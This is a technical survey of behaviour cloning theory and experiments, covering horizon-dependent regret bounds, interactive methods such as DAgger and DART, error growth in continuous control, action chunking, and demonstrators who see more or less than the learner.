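The horizon can still enter the bound through R or through log|Π|. A policy shared across time steps uses the same parameters at every step, so each demonstration supplies H examples for a single rule. Without sharing, the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step, with only one example per demonstration. If each step's rule has |Π₁| candidates, the whole policy has |Π₁|ᴴ, so log|Π| = H log|Π₁|.

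Foster and colleagues set out the four combinations. Here L stands for log|Π| with a shared policy and L₁ for log|Π₁|:

| | Sparse reward (R = 1) | Dense reward (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared across steps | L/n | HL/n |
| A separate rule for each step | HL₁/n | H²L₁/n |

With dense rewards, the total available reward also grows with H, so regret of HL/n is again L/n as a fraction of that total. Regret grows quadratically with H only when separate rules are combined with dense rewards.

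Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues studied this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, using policies that are tables with an independent entry for each situation at each step. If no demonstration fills an entry, the learner can't infer it from the rest of the table. They proved that regret of order |S|H²/n is then unavoidable in the worst case, where |S| is the number of situations, even if the learner can question the demonstrator while it acts. They also found that cloning has zero regret after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show that quadratic growth is possible. That example showed that some policy with a small ε can do badly, but not that cloning would choose such a policy.

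Neural networks, including those used for driving policies and language models, normally share parameters across steps. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) had already begun to go beyond tabular policies in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, and Foster and colleagues credit them with an earlier analysis of whole trajectories for linear policies.

### Demonstrators who vary their choices

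One mismatch is enough to eliminate a candidate when the demonstrator is deterministic, but people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator turns left 50 per cent of the time and a candidate would do so 55 per cent of the time, no single turn can rule the candidate out, so the learner has to compare frequencies. The number of observations needed to tell two such frequencies apart grows with one over the square of the gap between them.

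The regret bound becomes roughly R√(log|Π|/n), plus the earlier term. Halving the main term now takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the example above, ignoring constants, 1,000 demonstrations would give 0.27 instead of 0.074, and returning to 0.074 would take about 13,600. For dense rewards, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the same bound as H√(log|Π|/n). Randomness slows learning but adds no further dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues also refine the main term so that it shrinks when the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the reward.

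### What interaction can add

The case for interactive methods such as DAgger is weaker if cloning avoids a quadratic dependence on the horizon when policies are shared. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can improve on cloning's worst-case dependence on the horizon and the number of runs, even in tasks where it is easy to recover from mistakes.

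A small example shows why. A game starts on a rare level in one run out of n, and two candidate policies disagree only on that level. In n runs, the rare level fails to appear about 37 per cent of the time, no matter who is playing. The learner then has to guess between the policies, because it cannot query the expert about a level that has not come up. When the level does appear, a wrong guess loses up to one point at each of H steps, so expected regret is of order H/n, the same as for cloning. An expert who took over after a single mistake would recover at once and lose only one point, but that doesn't help a learner that never saw the level.

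The comparison counts whole runs, which suits cloning. A person who labels a rollout has to label every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, instead count individual labels. Their variant of DAgger asks for one label per rollout and updates the policy immediately. With N labels, its regret is of order uH log|Π|/N, where u is recoverability, as in DAgger's own guarantee. If each interactive label costs C times as much as one recorded step, cloning on the same budget has a bound of order RH log|Π|/(CN). Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 200 if R = 1,000 and u = 5.

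Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps each, with trained networks as demonstrators. On several of them, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. So DAgger can still be worth using despite the worst-case theorem, especially if someone can label single moments with little effort.

### Varying the horizon in practice

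To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used trained networks as demonstrators and recorded runs of different lengths. The imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. They scaled the rewards so that R would not grow with H, then compared regret at different horizons for the same number of demonstrations.

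Longer runs did not require more demonstrations in either Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks by moving its joints, or the Atari game BeamRider, where the player steers a ship and shoots at enemies. The discrete theory does not guarantee this result for Walker2d, whose actions are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially in tasks with continuous actions.

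Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated driving task and a text task using strings from a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right order. Each new character is an action, and the text so far is the situation. Longer strings may contain deeper nesting, which may require a more complex policy. If so, log|Π| rises with length, and the theory predicts that longer strings will need more demonstrations even though H does not appear in the bound.

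In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher was another small model with almost perfect accuracy. Cloning its answers was the fastest way to learn, ahead of methods in which the student wrote an answer and the teacher gave feedback on each piece of it.

On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the order was reversed, and all the interactive methods did substantially better than cloning. A model with 270 million parameters learned from one with a billion, which solved about 60 per cent of the problems. The tasks differ in many ways, but one difference that matters a great deal to the theory is that the smaller model here may have been unable to represent its teacher's policy.

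### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Realisability is the assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this assumption impractical. It could fail if, for example, a human driver responds to a sound that the car's network never receives.

Rohatgi and colleagues showed that if the best available policy is at squared Hellinger distance d from the demonstrator, cloning with the logarithmic loss can return a policy whose distance is of order dH over H steps, even with unlimited data. With d = 0.001, that is about 0.01 at 10 steps and 0.5 at 500. This happens because the loss adds up errors at single steps, and the policy with the smallest sum may not be the one whose whole runs are closest to the demonstrator's. The result can be even worse if the candidate policies can give zero probability to an action that the demonstrator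 takes.

They also proved that every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses, interactive or not, has this linear growth in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it in principle, but requires a computation that is impractical for large models. Foster and colleagues give examples of misspecified tasks where interaction can still help.

This may explain why extra laps of human driving did not help the racing kart, whose linear predictor was probably too simple to reproduce the driver's steering. It is also a precise version of Spencer and colleagues' explanation of why cloning does well in standard simulators.

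A larger network makes realisability more plausible, but it also raises log|Π|. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that even a perfect demonstrator may be too complicated to clone. If each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, and a demonstrator chooses evenly among some subset of them, there are 1,023 possible subsets per question and log|Π| is about 693. If the right marking scheme is one of a thousand candidates, the logarithm of the number of schemes is only about 7. They prove that likelihood training can fail when the marking scheme is simple but the demonstrator is not. Their alternative method aims to give one good answer rather than reproduce the demonstrator's habits, and it succeeds with a number of demonstrations proportional to the smaller logarithm.

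Human demonstrators also make mistakes, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers only matching the demonstrator, mistakes included. Sriraman and colleagues study how many demonstrations a learner needs to match the person's intended policy when a random action replaces the intended one with probability η at each of H steps. Learning from recordings alone can then require a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−H−2). At η = 0.05, this factor is about 3 for 20 steps, 187 for 100 and more than 30,000 for 200. If the learner can query the same noisy demonstrator in situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially with H.

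In a repeat of the addition task, the teacher had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each piece of text, after which everything it wrote was random. Cloning and the standard interactive methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Interaction worked only with the right training objective. The method based on the paper's theory, which has the student write its most probable answer and allows for the noise, reached perfect accuracy.

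### The same environment in training and testing

All these guarantees assume that the learner acts in the same environment as the demonstrator, with the same distribution of starting situations and the same responses to each action. The derivation relies on this when it treats the n demonstrations as a fair sample of the runs on which the learner will be tested. A policy that would often depart from the demonstrator in those runs would probably also disagree with some of the demonstrations, and so be ruled out.

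That link does not hold in a new kitchen, just as it did not for the quadratic bound. Suppose two policies act identically in every situation that can arise in the first kitchen, but one reaches for the wrong side of the cupboard in the second. They give the recorded actions the same probability, so they have the same loss, and no number of extra demonstrations in the first kitchen could separate them. The bound applies equally to both policies, and which one training selects depends on the network and the optimiser. The theorem explains why errors need not compound over a long task, but it gives no reason to expect the learned behaviour to carry over to a new environment.

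## Continuous control: why small errors can grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's actions exactly. That is possible with discrete actions such as joystick moves or words, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner almost never estimates one exactly from finite data. If a human turns the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.21, then under the discrete theory, that error is as bad as turning the wheel the other way.

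*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that more data does not solve this. Suppose the right action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, and never changes faster than that number does. With n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action, but in the worst case its probability of matching the action exactly is zero. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, who wrote the paper, sketch the reason in their slides for a talk, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*. They build the unknown function by adding up infinitely many waves, each finer and weaker than the last, and each either upright or inverted. No finite dataset is enough to tell which way up every wave is. The waves that remain unknown are too weak to affect the squared error much, but they prevent an exact match.

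The error rate ε in the quadratic bound is then 1, however much data there is. The log-loss result fails too, because the squared Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies is at its maximum if their actions always differ, however slightly. Rounding every action to one of a thousand levels would make exact matches possible again, but it would also introduce a small error at every step, and these errors can grow.

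### Disturbances that fade and disturbances that grow

Control theory writes x for the state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and u for the action. A system is stable, in the sense that matters here, if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step. To state this exactly, compare two runs of the same system, one with states xₜ and actions uₜ and the other with x′ₜ and u′ₜ. The system is stable if, for some constant C ≥ 1 and every pair of runs,

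‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where k runs from 1 to t. The first term is what remains of a difference in starting points, and the sum adds up what remains of each difference in actions. The constant C allows a disturbance to grow for a while before it fades. If the actions differ by δ at every step, the states never end up more than Cδ/(1 − ρ) apart. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, that is 5δ.

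A system is open-loop stable if disturbances fade under a fixed sequence of actions. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if disturbances fade when the policy chooses each action based on the current state. A pencil balanced on a fingertip is open-loop unstable, but a skilled person can make it closed-loop stable.

If the learner's closed loop is stable, errors compound only mildly. For costs that change no faster than the state and action, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the learner's total action error on the demonstrations, where L is the most the learner's action can change per unit change in the state. However, demonstrations only show the demonstrator's closed loop, which can be stable when the learner's is not.

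### A perfect fit that fails

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and the next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the action. Without control, the state moves 20 per cent further from zero at each step. The demonstrator chooses u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so any deviation from zero halves at each step.

If every demonstration starts at x = 0, the demonstrator never has anything to correct, and the recordings contain only zeros. The policy "always output 0" fits them perfectly. But if a disturbance moves the learner to x = 0.001, the deviation grows to 0.001 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9, in 50 steps. More demonstrations from x = 0 would not help, because they would also contain only zeros.

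A better learning algorithm would not help much either. The same recordings could have come from the system x′ = −1.2x + u, with a demonstrator who applies u = 0.7x. A learner that applies u = kx multiplies deviations by 1.2 + k in the first system and by −1.2 + k in the second. These factors differ by 2.4, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and deviations grow in at least one of the two systems whatever k the learner picks.

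In this one-dimensional case, a policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x avoids exponential error growth, because it reaches zero within two steps in either system. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy can reliably do this in enough dimensions. If a system may be unstable in open loop, any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations can suffer an error of order 2ᴴ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a fixed ceiling, even if its policy has a memory, acts at random or changes abruptly from one state to the next. The number of dimensions the proof requires grows only logarithmically with the horizon and is about 37 for 50 steps.

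The argument for exponential error growth also depends on the learner not knowing the equations that govern the system. An engineer who knew them could limit the search to policies that keep the system stable, but someone cloning a person's movements from video rarely has them.

### Noise that reveals the correction

An easy remedy in the one-dimensional example is for the machine to add a small random number z to each command while the demonstrator acts, so the system carries out −0.7x + z. If the first z is 0.01, the state moves to 0.01 and the demonstrator commands −0.007. This pair rules out "always play 0". If the noise continues with a standard deviation of 0.01, x will typically be about 0.012 away from zero, and each recorded command is one that moves x back toward zero. The learner doesn't need to estimate k accurately, since any value between −2.2 and −0.2 makes deviations shrink.

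Varied demonstrations can also prevent exponential error growth, without added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids it, even in systems that are unstable in open loop, if the demonstrator's closed loop is stable and the demonstrated states are sufficiently spread out. Roughly, the distribution of states at each step must be smooth and extend in every direction. The error bound then grows in proportion to the horizon. However, such spread is hard to achieve for a robot arm with a dozen joint angles and speeds.

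Thomas Zhang and colleagues weakened this requirement in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (ICLR 2026). Their method adds noise of a fixed size σ during about half of the demonstrations. If the demonstrator's closed loop is stable, and the system and both policies respond smoothly to changes in the state, then the learner's squared error over a run is at most of order H/σ² times its squared error on the mix of noisy and clean demonstrations. Larger noise therefore gives a better guarantee, within limits set by the smoothness. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't require anyone to watch the learner act or label its mistakes.

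The recording must store the command the demonstrator gave, without the added noise. In the example, storing −0.7x + z would scatter the data around the correct command, −0.7x, and the estimate of k from 100 steps would be off by about 0.09. A flexible network has more freedom to fit the scatter.

The clean half of the data matters because it covers states that the noisy runs can miss. Suppose the state x has many dimensions and follows x′ = x + u, and the demonstrator chooses u = −x, which returns the state to zero in one step. Random noise in many dimensions nearly always has about the same length, so the noisy runs land in a shell around zero and almost never at zero itself. A smooth learner could match the demonstrator everywhere in the shell and still be wrong in the middle, where it will spend most of its time, and a single clean run would expose this mistake.

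### How far off the path the data must reach

Zhang and colleagues also work out which states near the demonstrated path need covering. Let c = (1 − ρ)/C, where C and ρ describe the demonstrator's closed loop. If the learner's action is within cε of the demonstrator's at every state within ε of the path, then the learner stays within ε of the path, however long the run.

In the one-dimensional example, c is 0.5. At a distance ε from zero, the demonstrator's action would bring the state to 0.5ε. The action error of a learner that passes the test adds at most another 0.5ε, so the learner stays within ε of zero. "Always play 0" fails the test because its error is 0.7ε. The policy u = −0.3x passes with an error of 0.4ε, although it copies the demonstrator poorly.

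With more dimensions, this accuracy matters mainly in the directions where action errors can push the system. For example, a wrong motor command can move a gripper sideways but not the wall behind it. In the remaining directions, a much narrower margin, of order ε², is enough. The sensitive directions are given by the controllability Gramian W, a matrix that adds up the effects that small action errors at each earlier step still have on the current state. Noise of size σ spreads the demonstrated states around the path with a covariance of about σ²W, so the directions where errors have the largest effect automatically receive the most examples.

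Local coverage therefore means that the demonstrations must show how the demonstrator responds to deviations in every direction in which the learner's errors can noticeably push the system, out to about the distance those errors will take it. This definition uses distance, whereas Spencer and colleagues use a ratio of visits. When states are real numbers, that ratio becomes infinite almost as soon as the learner leaves the path, so it can't distinguish a deviation of a micrometre from one of a metre. ALVINN's shifted camera images also provided this kind of local coverage.

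### DART, DAgger and fixed noise

Roboticists were adding noise to demonstrations before this theory existed. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, reasoned that the noise should resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make. Those mistakes are unknown until the policy exists, so they alternated between the two. They recorded a batch of noisy demonstrations, trained a policy on all the data so far, and compared its actions with the demonstrator's. With π for the policy and π* for the demonstrator, the covariance of the next batch's noise was proportional to

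Σ = (1/H) Σₜ (π(xₜ) − π*(xₜ)) (π(xₜ) − π*(xₜ))ᵀ

averaged over demonstrations. If the policy errs mostly to the left and right, the noise then pushes mostly to the left and right. They scaled the result to match a guess at the final policy's error.

On simulated walking and running tasks, with programs as demonstrators, DART did about as well as DAgger. For Humanoid, a simulated human figure with many joints, it needed as little as a third of the computing time. The noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection, whereas the half-trained policies that DAgger ran received 80 per cent less reward than the demonstrator. When four people taught a real Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, DART performed 62 per cent better on average than behaviour cloning.

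Zhang and colleagues tested whether the noise needs to be fitted. They cloned trained networks on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure, and on Humanoid, in runs of 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected their data in five rounds, while the fixed-noise method collected all of its data at once. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large fixed noise performed much better than plain cloning and matched DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than both. They attribute DAgger's trouble on Humanoid to poor early rollouts, and DART's to shaping the noise too aggressively.

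In tests on HalfCheetah, with noise that shifted each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, storing the noisy commands ruined the policy, but storing the clean ones improved it. The exact share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

All the demonstrators in these newer tests were networks, which, unlike people, respond to a disturbance instantly and in the same way every time. Laskey and colleagues point out that their analysis assumes the noise doesn't change the demonstrator's policy, which may not hold for a person whose hand is being jostled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random pushes may also be unacceptable in delicate work.

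### Copying can make a stable system unstable

One might expect open-loop stability to make all this unnecessary, since the system then absorbs small errors by itself. It does not, and the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues again uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart. Here is their construction with convenient numbers. The state has two parts, p and q, and the action has two parts, u and v:

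| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.6p + 0.2q + v |
| System 2 | −0.9p + 0.6q + u | 0.2q + v |

Both systems are stable if the learner does nothing. In system 1, p on its own would grow by 40 per cent per step. But a positive p drives q down, which then pulls p back.

Every demonstration starts with p = 0. In both systems the demonstrator applies u = −0.6q and v = 0, which keeps p at zero while q shrinks by four fifths at each step, so the recordings are identical. The two demonstrators would respond differently if p were not zero, and each response would be stable in its own system, but the recordings never include these responses.

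A smooth learner that copies these recordings must apply roughly u = ap − 0.6q near the origin, where the data do not determine a. Cancelling 0.6q removes the link that pulled p back in system 1. Each step now multiplies a deviation in p by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. These factors are 2.3 apart, so again they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15 per cent per step in both systems, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

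In the full construction, p first moves away from zero because of the learner's error in a separate region where some runs start. The right action there is a complicated curved function, which the learner can only approximate.

The resulting theorem covers "simple" policies, which are smooth, have no memory, and add either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. For some stable problems, any such policy can have an error over H steps of order 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, again up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 at 100 steps and over two million at 300. If the error on demonstrations is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, a task 100 steps longer requires about 130 times as many for the same guarantee. The result applies to every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a simple policy, even if the algorithm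 knows the task's cost function.

In a simulation of a system like this, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a cloned policy performed worse as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tested there, because the system absorbed the random pushes. Policies outside the simple class, including diffusion policies, did better than plain cloning. Diffusion policies generate actions from random noise and can randomise differently in different states.

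These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment shows that continuous tasks need not behave this way. The theorem shows that a stable robot and a low training error are not always enough.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without taking new observations. In a stable system this has an advantage, though control engineers usually distrust acting without feedback. During a chunk, the learner can't make its own deviation worse by reacting to it, which in the example gives q time to pull p back.

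Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks remove the exponential growth in open-loop stable systems. They assume that the policy plans each chunk as if it were acting in some imagined model of the system, and that it is stable in that model, which need not be accurate. Take two runs that are a distance d apart when a chunk begins. Stability in the imagined model means that the planned actions differ by at most LCd at the first step, LCρd at the second, and so on. Putting these differences into the definition of stability for the real system, the gap after ℓ steps is at most

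Cρ^ℓ d + C²Lℓρ^(ℓ−1) d

The first term is what is left of the original gap, and the second is the effect of the different actions. Since ρ^ℓ falls much faster than ℓ rises, the gap is smaller at the end of a long enough chunk than at the start. With C = L = 1, a chunk of 3 steps is long enough if ρ = 0.5, and one of 13 steps if ρ = 0.8. The learner's squared error over the run is then at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, for any horizon.

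This argument requires the robot to carry out the chunk, because a learner that predicts sixteen actions and uses only the first still reacts at every step. The team tested this on Tool Hang, a precise simulated assembly task in the robomimic benchmark, with 100 demonstrations from a deterministic network that received the full state. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, and mattered more than the number of actions the policy predicted. Success fell again when chunks became too long, since carrying out 32 actions meant acting for more than a second and a half without using new observations. In a test with 50 demonstrations, adding noise to half of them also helped.

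On HalfCheetah, action chunks performed very badly. That system is unstable in open loop, so an early error keeps growing until the chunk ends. For example, in the system x′ = 1.2x + u, an error in the first action of a ten-step chunk grows to about five times its original size by the end of the chunk.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation for why chunks help. It compares chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tests a delayed policy that picks the delay at random each time. All the policies learned from human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent for Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and for Tool Hang.

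| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Action chunks | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Random delay | 93.6 | 71.8 |

Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues give three other reasons why it helps. People pause, for example after gripping a drawer handle, and the current observation alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. Older observations also contain less of the learner's accumulated error. Finally, a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several different past observations, and combining these predictions improves accuracy, as averaging several models does.

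Pauses can't fully explain why chunks help, because chunks also helped in Zhang and colleagues' test, where the demonstrator was a network that needed only the current state. The two theories also start from different assumptions. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that the system doesn't amplify disturbances. In that setting, chunks and delays of k steps both reduce the worst-case growth from 2ᴴ to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, that is still a factor of 26 billion. The bound stops depending on the horizon only if the system actively shrinks disturbances.

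### Where robots get their stability

A robot arm is often stable because a simple controller runs underneath the learned policy. The policy outputs a target position for the hand, and the controller adjusts the motors many times a second to move the hand towards it. Suppose the controller closes half the gap during each step of the policy. Then x′ = 0.5x + 0.5u, where u is the target, and the system is stable with ρ = 0.5. If the target is wrong by 1 centimetre for one step, the hand ends up 5 millimetres off, and a step later it is 2.5 millimetres off. If the policy controlled forces directly, a brief error would leave the hand moving at the wrong speed, and it would drift further away at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues remark that truly unstable systems are common in aeronautics but less so in robotic manipulation.

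A position controller that stabilises the hand does not necessarily stabilise the whole task. If the hand is 3 millimetres off, it may knock a peg over instead of grasping it, and correcting the hand's position will not stand the peg up again. Contact also changes the forces abruptly, which makes the smoothness assumption behind noise injection less accurate.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how often simulated robots behave as the theory of chunks assumes. At many points in twelve manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. If the trend was clear enough, he called a state stable when the fitted deviation at least halved over 24 steps, and unstable when it at least doubled. In each dataset, at most 5.5 per cent of the states were stable,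 between 3 and 31 per cent were unstable, and the rest were neither.

Over the first 8 steps, between 40 and 85 per cent of states were unstable. Deviations typically grew quickly and then levelled off, which is better than exponential growth but isn't the steady shrinking that the theorem requires. The type of command could explain the plateau. If the policy outputs a displacement from the hand's current position instead of a fixed target, then x′ = x + u, and an error neither grows nor fades. Stability also varied widely between states of the same task, whereas the theory uses one ρ for the whole system.

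Goyal then let the trained policies choose a new action at every step after the same small error. This often stopped the deviation from growing measurably, but clearly shrank it in only 3 to 88 states per task. Most of these policies had learned from successful demonstrations without added disturbances, so their weak corrections are consistent with a lack of local coverage. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states, but did not retrain the policies to test whether this improves their corrections.

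## Mazes and peg insertion: what changes when the demonstrator must explore

Noise and recorded recoveries help a learner that has strayed slightly from a demonstrated path. They help much less in a maze with different walls, where the demonstrated paths no longer lead to the goal. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by hiding part of each task from the demonstrators, who then had to search for the solution. Policies cloned from these demonstrators did better on new tasks than policies cloned from people who could see everything.

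### Searching a maze

The first tests used two games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. In maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In heist, the player has to collect keys to open a series of matching coloured locks and reach a gem. Twenty volunteers played the same 200 levels of each game twice, once with the whole level visible and once with only a small area around the player visible, which gave 4,000 demonstrations for each condition.

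The blindfold applied only to the people, and both policies trained on complete images of the level, so the datasets differed only in how the players behaved. Both networks also had memory, because a sensible search depends on where one has already looked.

Both policies scored close to the maximum on the training levels. On new levels, the policy cloned from blindfolded players kept improving as training went on, while the other policy got slightly worse.

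Blindfolded players took longer routes through the mazes, averaging 52 steps compared with 29 for players with a full view, so each of their demonstrations contained more data. Zisselman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on 100 maze levels, in which one policy received extra full-view demonstrations. The mouse scores 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
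|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, extra data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, but coverage might. Players who have to search walk into dead ends and back out, which players who can see the whole maze rarely do. The blindfolded demonstrations therefore contain recoveries from wrong turns that are largely missing from the sighted demonstrations, however many of those are collected.

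### Fitting pegs into hidden holes

In the second test, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. There were ten shapes, and the peg could start up to 60 degrees away from its reference angle. A person steered the arm while watching images from two cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software masked the hole in those images, so the person had to try different angles until the peg went in. With a star-shaped peg, masking the hole lengthened the average demonstration from 69 steps to 166. The policy again trained on unmasked images.

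Zisselman and colleagues also tried a cruder blindfold, which added random noise to every pixel the person saw. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained only on the square and the star, with 24 attempts per shape.

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's own success | Square (seen) | Star (seen) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
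| Noise up to 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Noise up to 170 | 95 | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Noise up to 200 | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

These are large effects, although the researchers gave the peg demonstrations themselves and knew what they hoped to find. The blindfold also helped on the shapes in the training data, which didn't require generalising to a new task. Part of its benefit therefore probably comes from local coverage, because a person who can't see the hole has to correct many misaligned pegs.

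More exploration did not always improve results. The mildest noise hardly changed how widely the demonstrators turned the peg (by one measure, from 3.17 to 3.26), yet it raised the policies' success rate on the plus shape from 20 to 96 per cent. Stronger noise made the demonstrators turn the peg more widely, but the policies did worse.

### What the demonstrator's knowledge costs

Zisselman and colleagues support their experiments with a bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy for each task, averaged over all tasks it might meet. Suppose people demonstrate m tasks, n times each. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, and up to constants,

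shortfall ≲ RH [ E₁ + E₂ + √(I |A| log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π|m/δ) / n ]

R is again the range of the total reward, H the horizon, |A| the number of possible actions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The terms in brackets account for the ways the clone can choose a wrong action, and multiplying by RH converts these errors into lost reward.

- E₁ is how often the demonstrator's action differs from the best one. It can be zero when only success counts, since a slow route to the cheese earns as much as a fast one. It rises when the blindfold is so thick that the demonstrator starts to fail.
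- E₂ is the share of recorded actions that the clone does not reproduce after training.
- The square root covers the step from demonstrated tasks to new ones. I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases actions on, or roughly how much the demonstrator's decisions depend on knowing which task this is.
- The last term, for new runs of the demonstrated tasks, comes from Foster and colleagues' result.

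With 256 equally likely mazes, I is 8 bits if the demonstrator knows which maze it is and acts on all of that knowledge. If the demonstrator can tell only which of four equal groups the maze belongs to, I is 2 bits. Reducing I to a quarter halves √(I/m), as does increasing m fourfold. With 200 demonstrated levels, this blindfold therefore reduces √(I/m) as much as adding 600 levels would.

If demonstrations are tailored to each maze, a learner can fit them in many ways that fail in other mazes, such as memorising one route per maze. A rule like "try the next unexplored corridor" is the same in every maze, so a few mazes are enough to demonstrate it.

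The bound is useful only for predicting the direction of the effect, not its size. With 4 actions, 200 levels, 500 steps, I = 8 bits and δ = 1 per cent, the square-root term alone gives a shortfall of over 400, but the real shortfall cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes a deterministic demonstrator and a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the robot arm. The experiments never varied I separately from the places the demonstrators visited, so they can't show whether I or coverage matters more.

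### Demonstrators who know what the learner cannot see

A blindfolded demonstrator knows less than the learner, but in practice demonstrators often know more, because a person standing beside a robot can see things its cameras cannot. According to *RAIL* (2026), the learner can match the demonstrator exactly if the demonstrator's actions depend only on what the learner observes. When two situations look the same to the learner but the demonstrator treats them differently, more demonstrations do not help. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the imitation gap.

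*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates the problem with an agent in the middle of a corridor whose goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only nearby squares. Suppose each end is 20 squares away and the student can see one square ahead. A sensible searcher walks to one end and turns round if the goal isn't there, which takes at most 58 steps. A student that imitates the teacher goes left or right at random at every step, because half of the demonstrations go each way. It needs 361 steps on average just to see either end.

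A clone with memory would fail differently. In the demonstrations, a first step to the left is always followed by more steps to the left. So after one random step to the left, the clone would keep going left. Half the time it would reach the wrong end, a situation that no demonstration contains.

Leo Gao describes the general problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Let x be what the learner observes and z what only the demonstrator knows. A perfectly trained clone then follows

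π(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) π*(a | x, z)

Drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to guessing z and then acting as the demonstrator would after observing that value. The clone copies the demonstrator's confidence without the knowledge that justified it. It also doesn't ask for the answer, because the demonstrator already knew it and didn't ask. Gao adds that nothing in the clone's behaviour shows that it is guessing. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, discourages overconfidence because overconfident actions earn less reward, though it needs a reward that the learner can't exploit in unintended ways.

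In the opposite mismatch, where the demonstrator knows less than the clone, the clone wastes effort gathering information it doesn't need. Gao considers this less dangerous. Blindfolding the demonstrator creates this mismatch on purpose, so the cloned mouse may explore corridors even though the cheese is visible in its input.

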